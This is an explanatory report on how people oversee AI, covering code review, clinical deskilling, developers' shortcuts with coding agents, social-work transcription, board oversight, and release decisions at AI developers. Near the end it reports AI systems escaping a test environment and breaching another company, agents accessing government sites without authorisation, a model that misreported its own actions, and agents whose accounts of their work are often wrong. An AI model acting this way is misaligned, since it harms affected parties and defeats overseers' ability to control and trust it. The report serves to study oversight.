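He and colleagues call a review substantive if it contains a comment written by a person. This measure is rough because a reviewer may read sound code closely and have nothing to add. The records of individual reviewers are more informative. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as though reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and approved the additional work with little scrutiny.

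Reviewers don't seem to have been especially trusting of AI-written code. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to receive human review. After the mandate, these pull requests received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merging. The loss of review affected the company's output as a whole, and was partly due to a company policy, introduced late in the period, of sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

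The software showed no sudden drop in quality, as the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. But some defects surface only after months or in an outage, and the researchers had no data on either kind. With fewer people reading the code, reversals may also be a worse indicator than before, since someone has to find a fault before reversing the change that caused it. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on AI tools, so the figures may not apply to more cautious employers.

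Open-source projects, where outsiders can propose changes to publicly available software through pull requests, show a similar mixture. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person together with an AI closed without any explicit review. Among these, contributors with little ownership of the code won approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for work that people did without AI. Human reviewers who do engage often work harder on AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. During a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, an open-source maintainer rejected harmful code.

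### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Override rates and review times measure how reviewers use their skills. Working with AI might weaken those skills, and a reviewer who can no longer do the task unaided will struggle to notice when the AI fails at it.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of patients prevent more cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The centres switched the tool on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

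In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before an AI tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 patients after (22.4 per cent). The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

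The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colorectal screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly, but the researchers had no data on how long each search took. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was below the rate before the tool was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI.

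The study had other weaknesses. The decline was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, where chance alone was likely to produce some decline. The number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear from the study whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations without AI.

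Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to forget how to find an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Those are failures of commitment more than of competence, and a refresher course might not correct them.

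A later trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure related but not identical to the Polish one. Among experienced doctors the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it, which after adjustment was not significantly different from their initial rate.

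After the AI was removed, experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The comparable figure for adenomas in the Polish study was 0.69. The Norwegian result is hard to reconcile with a decline that large, but it is compatible with a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues also studied few doctors, and three of the seven inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Neither study tested whether doctors caught the AI's mistakes while using it.

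### What a low override rate can mean

A reviewer who changes 1 per cent of outputs may be working with a good system, unable to recognise its errors, indifferent to them, or afraid to intervene. As the example of reviewers B and C showed, reviewers with equal override rates can differ greatly in ability.

An organisation that doesn't know which outputs were wrong can estimate how many its reviewers missed by having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of approved cases. Suppose experienced caseworkers had rechecked 500 of the profiles that Polish clerks left unchanged. The clerks' low override rate would look reasonable if the caseworkers had disagreed with two of them, but 50 disagreements would mean the clerks were missing a great deal, and the job centre would need more information to explain why.

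| Explanation | Extra data that would support it |
|---|---|
| The system is good | Independent reviewers find few errors in a random sample of approved cases |
| Ignorance | The reviewer opens the files and takes time over them, but still misses errors, even when rewarded for finding them |
| Indifference | The reviewer approves files unopened or within seconds, but finds errors when careful work is rewarded |
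| Fear | The reviewer points out errors in confidence but approves them on the record; overrides increase when they no longer need a supervisor's approval |

Indifference is easy to confuse with overwork, because both lead to unopened files and quick approvals. Comparing a reviewer's busy days with quiet ones would help distinguish them. If the reviewer reads carefully whenever the queue is short, the employer needs more reviewers. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of reviews with comments held steady at three a month, which suggests a shortage of time, but the data don't include a quiet period after the increase that could test this.

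Fear is the hardest of the four to find in a log, because a reviewer who wanted to override but was afraid to leaves the same entry as one who agreed. An employer could add a button that lets reviewers approve an output while recording that they disagree with it. It could also check what happened to reviewers who overrode the system, including how often supervisors refused and whether the override came up in their next appraisal. In Allegheny County, comparing how often screeners asked to drop a mandatory investigation with how often supervisors agreed would show how much resistance the screeners met.

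## What practitioners say about their oversight work

Interviews can fill gaps in logs because reviewers can explain why they approved something, what they didn't understand and whose reaction they feared. Since 2023, researchers have asked software developers, executives, doctors, social workers and exam graders about overseeing AI. The most common complaint is that there is too much to check in the time available. Many also know too little about the system or the subject. Few describe managers who punish disagreement, but the researchers mostly asked about other things.

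### How developers oversee coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about AI agents that write and change software. All used agents at work at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. If AI literacy were enough for good oversight, these developers should be good overseers.

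The researchers asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and sorted the answers into four forms of oversight.

| Form | What developers do | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Write standing instructions, limit the agent's autonomy, list what it may never delete | They know little about how the agent works and feel they have little control |
| Co-planning | Draft a plan with the agent, split the task into small parts, write the crucial piece of code themselves | They can't tell in advance how much detail the agent needs |
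| Real-time monitoring | Watch the agent's log and stop it if it goes wrong | Redirecting an agent midway seldom works |
| Post hoc review | Read the code, run tests, ask for corrections | The code is unfamiliar, and each correction means reviewing it again |

A priori control and co-planning take place before there is any output to approve or reject, so an override rate doesn't capture them. A developer who plans well may have little left to correct. The developers differed in how much of this work they did. Some spent a long time on configuration, one used the default settings, and another had no say in it because a different team had set up the agent.

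Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers had split their tasks into small parts, which the agents finished quickly. People who give an agent a task lasting several hours might need to watch it more closely, and would have more code to review at the end.

### Shortcuts in reviewing code

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts in how developers reviewed finished work. One was to treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One developer said they read only the plan and the final result. But another developer estimated that an agent's explanation of its own actions was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and said it always sounded confident.

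Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Test results are much quicker to read than code, but they reveal only the faults that someone thought to test for, and sometimes the agent writes the tests too. The researchers cite earlier studies of code that passed its tests and still didn't work. One developer was willing to stop reading code altogether if people took full responsibility for the tests.

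Developers also saved time by skimming function names, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram they had asked the agent to draw.

Finally, the developers trusted the agent when they lacked the knowledge to judge its work. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." That review would look thorough in a log. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although both agents could make the same mistake.

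The developer who didn't know Go lacked subject knowledge, which familiarity with AI can't replace. Relying on plans, tests and skimming has more to do with effort. These developers knew that agents make mistakes and still looked for ways to avoid reading everything. AI literacy did not prevent shortcuts, at least among people who had rated their own experience with agents and passed a short check by the interviewer.

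It is less clear whether the shortcuts were a failure of commitment. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and call the shortcuts necessary adaptations. At first they disagreed, with one researcher seeing risky shortcuts and another seeing ways of coping. They resolved this by returning to what the developers had said about their motives. That is a weak basis for ruling out laziness, since few people would admit to it in an interview.

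A better reason for believing the developers is that they adjusted their effort to the stakes. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Another read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues made decisions in meetings that depended on the developer knowing exactly how it worked. A third said they sometimes checked an agent's additions to existing software more strictly than a person's. But the researchers did not examine any of the code, so there is no way to tell how many errors the shortcuts let through.

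### What makes the work worth doing

Many overseers, unlike the developer who read every line, have no colleagues who would notice if they skipped something, and they spend their time confirming work that is usually correct. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied how people experience this kind of work and what might keep them motivated.

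Researchers held four workshops with three participants each. Six participants were computer science students and six were psychology researchers, mostly doctoral students. All had graded exams before. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers that an AI had already marked, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them to try out approaches they might use if they did this regularly. In a second session, the participants designed a better interface on paper.

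Most participants began by regrading everything themselves. They soon found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless, bored or tired. On reflection, they preferred to check a selection, such as very high or low marks, unusual answers, or students just below the pass mark. Some favoured the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

The purpose of the task made the biggest difference to how participants felt about it. One who tried to keep AI errors from failing students enjoyed the task more than the others in the group. Another in the same group, who looked for undeserved full marks, felt bad about taking points away. The Greek teachers who didn't lower overly generous grades may have felt the same. An overseer who checks only the cases that feel worthwhile may therefore miss a whole class of errors.

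Participants also wanted to know what their job was, how the AI reached its marks, and what other graders were finding. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with a psychological model of good work and arrived at twelve points for designers to consider, under five headings:

- **Stimulating:** vary the skills that reviewers use, and let them contribute something they find meaningful.
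- **Mastery:** help them understand the AI and their own role, and show them what their interventions changed.
- **Autonomous:** give them some choice over when and how they review.
- **Relational:** connect them with other overseers and with the people affected, and consider how they relate to the AI.
- **Tolerable:** keep the workload manageable, and separate the reviewer's duties from the AI's.

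Some of these points conflict with good oversight. Participants wanted to discuss marks with an AI that behaved like a colleague, which Faas and colleagues warn could make reviewers more biased or too reliant on the system. Some groups also removed the button for accepting each test, so that reviewers would not regrade everything. That might make the work more bearable, but students whose answers nobody opened would get no substantive review. Where the ICO's test applies, their results would count as decisions made by the software alone.

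The researchers did not report how many grading errors the participants found. The workshops therefore provide ideas about motivation, but it is still unclear whether more motivated graders would catch more errors. Twenty minutes is also too short to learn what would keep someone motivated through a third year of the same work.

### Social workers and clinicians

Social workers in Britain increasingly use AI to transcribe and summarise their conversations with clients. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils about these tools. Many said the tools saved time, but they disagreed about how accurate the results were and who was responsible for oversight.

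In principle, social workers sign off everything before it goes into a client's file. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care, some spend an hour checking the AI's text, while others skim it within minutes and paste it into the record. Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?* reports checking times from a few minutes to hours and says it is unclear how much checking these texts need.

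The errors can be serious. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a campaign group's summary, describes a tool that recorded suicidal thoughts when the client had never mentioned any. Another social worker said that a tool might write about "fishfingers or flies or trees" when a child was talking about their parents fighting. A stray mention of fish fingers is easy to notice, but a false and plausible reference to suicide is harder to spot, and the social worker may have to rely on memory to catch it.

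Social workers who were in the room do remember what was said, much as the hotline screeners in Allegheny County had heard the call. But Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers, quoted by CARE, said of the study that the time spent writing helps people make sense of what they have heard. If a tool does the writing, the reviewer may understand the case less well and be less likely to notice a mistake.

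Social workers are fully accountable for what AI tools write despite a lack of training and guidance, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026). CASCAIDr adds that managers' demands and local rules on the format of records can use up the time these tools save. If a manager fills that time with more cases, social workers will have little left to check what the tools write.

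In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), doctors felt they had to read every AI-drafted report on patients with chronic diseases in full, although they raised only one minor concern across 24 cases. They worried about harm to patients. The paper also points to legal liability and notes that malpractice insurance often excludes incidents involving AI. A better interface could not relieve the doctors of the duty to check each report.

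The doctors' behaviour fits the effort model, since a missed error could injure a patient or end a career. But accountability does not make everyone careful, since some social workers skim even though they are fully accountable too. The doctors may also have read carefully because they knew researchers were studying them and there were only 24 cases.

Experience may also affect what clinicians do with an AI's output. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study in nephrology and obstetrics, senior clinicians treated the output as a hypothesis and looked for evidence in the patient's data. Junior clinicians used it more to help them cope with large amounts of data. The study combined interviews with usage records, which showed that senior clinicians frequently inspected the curves on the screen. The researchers interpret this as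 careful checking, but clinicians who found the display confusing could have produced the same records.

### Pressure from the business

Executives see different obstacles from the people who check individual cases. For *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Salgado-Criado (2025) interviewed ten executives in Spain between March and May 2023. They worked for airlines, hotels, banks and retailers and used AI mainly to forecast demand, set prices and assess risks. Only the banking executives were responsible for AI that the EU AI Act would treat as high-risk.

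All of these companies had put a person in charge of oversight, mainly so that someone would be accountable. The executives thought this person needed to understand both the business and the model. A bank manager described a customer who wrote, sarcastically, "You must be proud of what you just did". The software classified the message as joyful, but the bank was about to lose the customer. An overseer who looked only at the totals for joyful and angry messages would have missed this.

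However, people can rarely read every message. A hotel chain's software may set a price each day for every type of room, in every hotel, for every future date, so a person can look only at the cases it flags as exceptional. The executives also said that staff examine a new system closely at first, then move to checking overall results once it has proved reliable, and may by then trust it too much. The effort model predicts this decline in scrutiny, but the evidence here comes from managers' recollections, not measurements.

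Incentives could weaken oversight further. Salgado-Criado reports that companies often judge the analysts who oversee AI by business results, and that organisational pressure can bias them. Several interventions that executives described served the company's interests. A retailer overrode its pricing model to clear excess stock. A hotel company changed how its software chose photographs because the pictures were good for bookings but didn't suit the brand. Some executives said overseers should also consider whether customers would find a price acceptable. But interviews about low-risk systems can't show whether the same people would intervene for a customer at the company's expense.

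For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK who worked in AI-related roles, including IT security, data analysis and customer support. Six saw a conflict between fairness and profit. One argued that overseers who own shares in the company can't choose impartially between profit and ethics. Two said auditors face financial pressure to approve a company's compliance.

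Thirteen of the 15 practitioners said that people must be able to understand a model's decisions, and 13 complained that companies were rushing to adopt AI without paying enough attention to the risks. Only four raised the education of professionals as a concern. One of the four blamed the lack of knowledge on management's haste, saying that their employer had introduced AI without teaching staff about its dangers. The counts are a rough guide, since someone who didn't raise a topic may still have had a view on it. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, and many answers were about the industry in general rather than reviews the practitioners had carried out.

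### Exercises in moral judgement

Training usually addresses what overseers know. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) describes an attempt to strengthen overseers' moral judgement and sense of responsibility, which comes closer to what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilots in 2024, with 13 employees of a digital services company in Milan, 20 participants in a research workshop, and 15 university students.

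Participants read about an AI system and wrote down what worried them and what they would recommend, choosing the point they thought most important. They then sat in a circle and read their notes aloud without comment, while the others wrote down what they heard. Each person also picked a recommendation from someone else. In Milan, where the session lasted four hours, small groups then agreed on a shortlist. The other sessions lasted 90 minutes and did not include this step.

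The Milan group discussed an assistant that their own company was building to answer employees' questions. They rated the exercise an average of 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.2 for prompting ethical reflection, and the company used a report of the results in developing the assistant. Participants in the research workshop discussed a fictional tutoring program and tended to write stock phrases such as "human in the loop". Crafa and Scantamburlo suspect that the subject felt more theoretical to these participants.

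Nobody in the pilots reviewed an AI's output, so the results don't show that the exercise makes people better or more willing overseers. The pilots also had no comparison group, and the researchers led the sessions, which may have encouraged polite feedback. Still, one employee in Milan wrote, "There is a great desire to prove that AI, this AI, is useful," and added that this sometimes kept people from thinking about risks. Employees may find it easier to write this on an anonymous worksheet than to say it to the head of the project.

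### Knowledge, workload and backing

The accounts differ in where they place the blame.

| Who | Knowledge | Workload | Backing and incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Unfamiliar languages; little information about the agent | Large volumes of code; a new review after each correction | Little criticism of managers |
| Exam graders | Unsure of their role and of the AI's reasoning | Too many answers to grade again | No real employer involved |
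| Social workers | Too little training and guidance | Thorough checking can take hours | Managers' demands use up the time saved |
| Doctors reviewing reports | Not a main complaint | Every report needs a full reading | Fear of liability |
| Executives | Overseers need to know both the business and the model | Too many decisions to check one by one | Companies judge analysts by business results |
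| Industry professionals | Staff not taught about risks | Too little time or money to test for bias | Profit conflicts with fairness |

People who review cases talk most about volume and time. Those who see more of the organisation mention incentives more readily. This may reflect what each group can observe, but it is also more comfortable to blame a full queue than one's own carelessness. Similarly, an executive may find it easier to discuss analysts' skills than the targets that executives set.

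Developers' admissions that they skimmed code or relied on tests deserve more trust than claims of diligence, because the developers gained nothing by telling researchers this. A log like the one He and colleagues analysed would be a useful check on a developer or doctor who claims to read everything. People who volunteer for these studies may also be more careful than their colleagues, since people who take no interest in oversight are unlikely to spend an hour discussing it.

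The lack of complaints from developers about their managers is especially hard to interpret. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, which sells coding agents, and so did the researchers who interviewed them. Dhanorkar and colleagues had not planned this, but developers elsewhere were reluctant to take part because of confidentiality agreements and competition between companies. Those at Microsoft felt freer to share details with colleagues, though they may have felt less free to criticise the company's enthusiasm for AI. The five from other companies described similar experiences, but they are too few to show whether working for Microsoft affected what developers said.

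Staff who want more support may mean clearer rules, as the professionals interviewed for the Joint Research Centre's study did, rather than protection from an angry boss. To find out whether fear plays a part, an interviewer could ask what happened to the last person who overrode the system. Employees may find it easier to give a fact than an opinion of their manager.

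## Boards, committees and executives who can stop a system

Executives and directors can withdraw an AI system entirely, and they help determine whether managers back reviewers who override it. Surveys suggest that many companies are unsure how they would use the power to withdraw a system, and that few boards know much about AI. The clearest evidence that a company is willing to step in comes from OpenAI, which paused training and held back a model in 2026, but mostly after something had gone wrong.

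### How stopping a system differs from reviewing a case

A director seldom, if ever, votes on stopping a system, and so gets little practice at it, unlike a hiring manager, who may judge hundreds of applicants a year.

Directors also depend on the people they oversee for information. Board members hear about AI straight from the chief executive and other top executives, according to Fortune's (2026) report on a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer. In that survey, 49 per cent of executives named data quality, infrastructure and security as a top factor, compared with 18 per cent of board members. Hiring software that fails on bad recordings has a fault of this kind. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026) summarises a survey in which executives most often said that management could make boards more effective by being more transparent about key risks or internal challenges (32 per cent).

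Stopping a system also costs the organisation money, while much of the harm from leaving it on may fall on others. Suppose halting a hiring system would cost a company £10 million, and leaving it on with a fault would do £200 million of damage, of which the company would pay £20 million in fines and settlements. If a halt would prevent all the damage, directors who count only the company's money should order one when they think a fault is more than 50 per cent likely, while directors who count everyone's losses should order one above 5 per cent. A board that thinks a fault is 40 per cent likely and does nothing may understand the system well but give little weight to the people it affects.

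### Whether anyone can carry out a halt

A board's order to stop has no effect unless someone knows how to carry it out. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure IT systems, polled more than 3,400 people working in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology (*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026). Of these, 56 per cent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32 per cent believed they could do it within an hour, and 7 per cent said it would take longer. Thirty-nine per cent did not know whether they had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI.

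Fifty-six per cent of respondents answered "don't know", but many respondents may have no part in shutting systems down. A privacy specialist could give that answer at a company whose engineers rehearse a shutdown every month, so the figure doesn't show that 56 per cent of organisations can't stop their AI. Among the respondents who gave an estimate, about four in five said a shutdown would take an hour or less, but the poll doesn't show how many had ever tried one.

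Respondents also disagreed about who would answer for a failure. Twenty-eight per cent named the board or executives, 18 per cent the chief information or technology officer and 13 per cent the head of information security, while 20 per cent did not know.

For *Most Organizations Have AI Governance; Few Say It Works in Practice* (2026), the American Arbitration Association had the research firm iResearch survey 500 senior legal and executive leaders at large organisations in the United States and Canada. Only 21 per cent of the chief executives said they held final authority over deploying AI. Carbone's *When Tech Leads and Legal Follows* (2026) covers the first 262 responses, in which 57 per cent said the chief technology or information officer had the final say over new AI systems and 5 per cent named the chief legal officer.

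A technology chief probably understands the system better than a director, but may also have chosen it and promised savings from it. That creates a conflict of interest like that of the hiring manager who both uses the scores and oversees them. The figures are also about who approves a new system, and someone else may have the power to stop one already in use.

The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Governance Gap* reports that only 33 per cent of organisations had a clear process for escalating problems when AI goes wrong, while 42 per cent handled incidents informally, case by case. Just 4 per cent applied their governance rules when retiring a system. Among organisations that used AI extensively, 63 per cent had a clear escalation process, compared with 3 per cent of those with limited use. Companies may learn to handle incidents as they use more AI, or respondents who are proud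 of their AI programme may overrate how well they govern it.

### What directors know about AI

In 2026, several organisations asked how well boards understand AI. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) is the largest recent survey of directors alone. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) compares directors' answers with those of chief executives, and The Conference Board, a business membership organisation and think tank, asked executives about their boards.

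| Survey | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| PwC | About 600 directors of US public companies | 71% said their board needed stronger AI skills |
| BCG | 274 directors, worldwide | 75% rated their AI knowledge as level with or ahead of their peers' |
| BCG | 351 chief executives, worldwide | Nearly 40% said their board lacked an informed view of how AI is changing growth strategy |
| The Conference Board | 130 executives, largely from US public companies | 23% called their board highly fluent in AI; 25% said it had low or no fluency |
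| ISACA | More than 3,400 IT audit, security and privacy staff | 38% were confident in their board's understanding of and action on AI risks |

These results are hard to combine. The directors in BCG's survey compared themselves with their peers, so a director could truthfully claim to match the others even if none of them understood AI. PwC let directors choose up to three skills their board should strengthen, so its 71 per cent figure counts the directors who see a gap without measuring how large it is.

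Boards seem to give expertise low priority when they recruit directors. In PwC's survey, 81 per cent of directors considered a candidate's fit with the board's culture and ways of working very important, compared with 27 per cent for specialised expertise such as AI or cybersecurity. A director chosen for fitting in may also be reluctant to push to stop a system when that would be unpopular.

Even a knowledgeable director needs good information. According to OKDIARIO's *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA*, a Spanish news report on the PwC survey, 82 per cent of directors rated their information on measures that link AI's results and risks to business performance as fair or poor, or said they received none.

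Company filings provide evidence of directors' AI expertise that doesn't depend on their opinions of their own knowledge. The Conference Board examined disclosures by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, and found that AI expertise among directors rose from 1.5 per cent in 2021 to 2.7 per cent in 2025. Its press release is unclear about whether these are percentages of directors or of companies. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) cites another report, which found that 13 per cent of S&P 500 companies had at least one director with AI-related expertise. Both findings can be right if the first counts directors and the second counts companies, or if they define expertise differently.

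ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that 245 of 3,048 US companies, or 8 per cent, disclosed board-level oversight of AI. Some of the others may have such oversight without disclosing it.

### Self-reports and sponsors

Most of the survey figures are people's opinions of themselves or their colleagues, which may be unreliable. In PwC's survey, 49 per cent of directors thought their boards' self-assessments were not candid enough. In the logic-test experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people with higher AI literacy judged their own results less accurately, so even well-informed directors may rate themselves inaccurately.

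Many of the sponsors also gain if readers conclude that boards need help. PwC and BCG advise companies, and ISACA sells AI courses and three AI credentials. *AAA® Showcases AI Governance Best Practices and Proprietary Insights at Legalweek 2026* (2026), a press release from the arbitration association, promotes both the survey and guidance on AI governance. Carbone, the association's general counsel, uses the early results to argue that legal teams should be more involved. OnBoard (2026), which sells software to boards, used its survey to measure their interest in buying a "secure AI solution".

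A commercial interest can affect which figures an organisation emphasises, even if the figures are accurate. The arbitration association stresses that only 22 per cent of respondents were very confident they could show regulators or auditors evidence of their governance decisions. Another 72 per cent were somewhat confident, so 94 per cent had at least some confidence.

BCG reports that directors who are less confident in their AI knowledge are more likely to think their company is moving too slowly. This finding may rest on only about five people, because the accompanying chart appears to cover only the directors who called themselves uncertain, who made up 2 per cent of the 274 directors.

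### Who can block a release at OpenAI and Anthropic

For every new model, AI developers have to decide whether to stop, so they face this decision more often than other companies do. According to OpenAI's page *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, its Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The advisory group consists of OpenAI staff.

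When OpenAI reorganised its board's safety committee in September 2024, it said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee. The committee therefore had at least one member who could question a technical report in detail, and none who worked for Altman. But all four sat on OpenAI's board, so they were not independent of the company.

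The committee can judge a model only from tests that somebody has run. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Under Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether to go ahead with a model. The officer was Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder who is also the company's chief science officer. If the two decided to go ahead, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. Amodei and Kaplan were among the people best qualified to understand the models, but as founders and shareholders they stood to lose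 a great deal from a long delay.

### Stops and a dropped pledge in 2026

Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

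An unconditional pledge is most useful when stopping would put a company at a serious disadvantage, as in a close race with a competitor. The change therefore makes Anthropic less likely to stop in that situation. It shows that a voluntary rule does little to constrain the people who can rewrite it, but not that anyone ignored a particular danger. Anthropic's leaders may have decided that they would not keep the old promise while rivals carried on, and preferred to admit it.

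CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that, over the summer, two models OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and breached another AI company, Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models shortly after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

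On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in telling users what it had done. It was better than earlier models at persisting when a task became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within scope.

The training pauses are evidence of commitment because they delay products OpenAI wants to sell. The strength of that evidence depends on how much OpenAI lost by pausing, which outsiders can't easily estimate. OpenAI still had other models to sell, and its engineers could do other work during the pauses.

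The pauses are weaker evidence of competence. Executives don't need much AI literacy to see a problem after their agents have broken into another company. Resuming safely takes more knowledge because somebody has to judge whether the new safeguards work, and under OpenAI's condition, OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of both competence and commitment. By OpenAI's account, its researchers raised the concerns before the public had the model, and the company gave up a release because of them. But OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Another incident after a summer of them would have been very damaging, and the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. It is also unclear from Jain's statement whether the Safety and Security Committee made the decision, approved it or only heard about it.

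Outsiders see the models and training runs that a developer stops, but not the doubts that executives heard and dismissed before approving others. If they know of two or three stops, they cannot tell whether the company stops half of its dangerous projects or a twentieth of them.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Outside evaluators working inside a company could see some of those approvals. CBS News reports that Amodei has called for external evaluation of the industry's models and that Altman endorsed the idea. Anthropic has committed to embedding such evaluators, and Altman has pledged that OpenAI will do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

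Embedded evaluators could give a board committee a source of information other than the executives it oversees. They would need to see test results before a release and be free to speak to the committee directly. If they could also publish their disagreements, outsiders would learn when a company had overruled them. However, they would evaluate the models, not the knowledge of the people who decide what to do with them.

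On 29 September, Trump and executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check that the committee exists, meets and receives the right reports, but its members might still not understand those reports or be willing to act on them. Two of the practitioners interviewed by McCormack and colleagues also warned that auditors may hesitate to fail a client that pays them.

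None of these measures tests competence. In BCG's survey, 80 per cent of directors said that prospective board members should have to demonstrate an understanding of how AI can reshape the company's industry, but a candidate could do that by describing new products and savings. A director deciding whether to halt a hiring system would need to know how it fails, whom the failures hurt, and what questions to ask when staff report no problems.

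## What experts conclude about human oversight

People who study oversight can judge whether findings from radiology, child-welfare hotlines and coding tools agree, and whether a remedy has worked outside a laboratory. But they haven't watched a particular company's recruiters, so they can't tell its board whether any of those recruiters would catch a wrong score. Experts also rely on the same experiments and logs as everyone else, so a finding doesn't become stronger when several of them repeat it.

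### The Dagstuhl seminar

From 29 June to 4 July 2025, researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to discuss human oversight of AI. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists 29 participants from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. Nearly all worked at universities or research institutes and, judging by their affiliations, none oversaw AI systems for a living.

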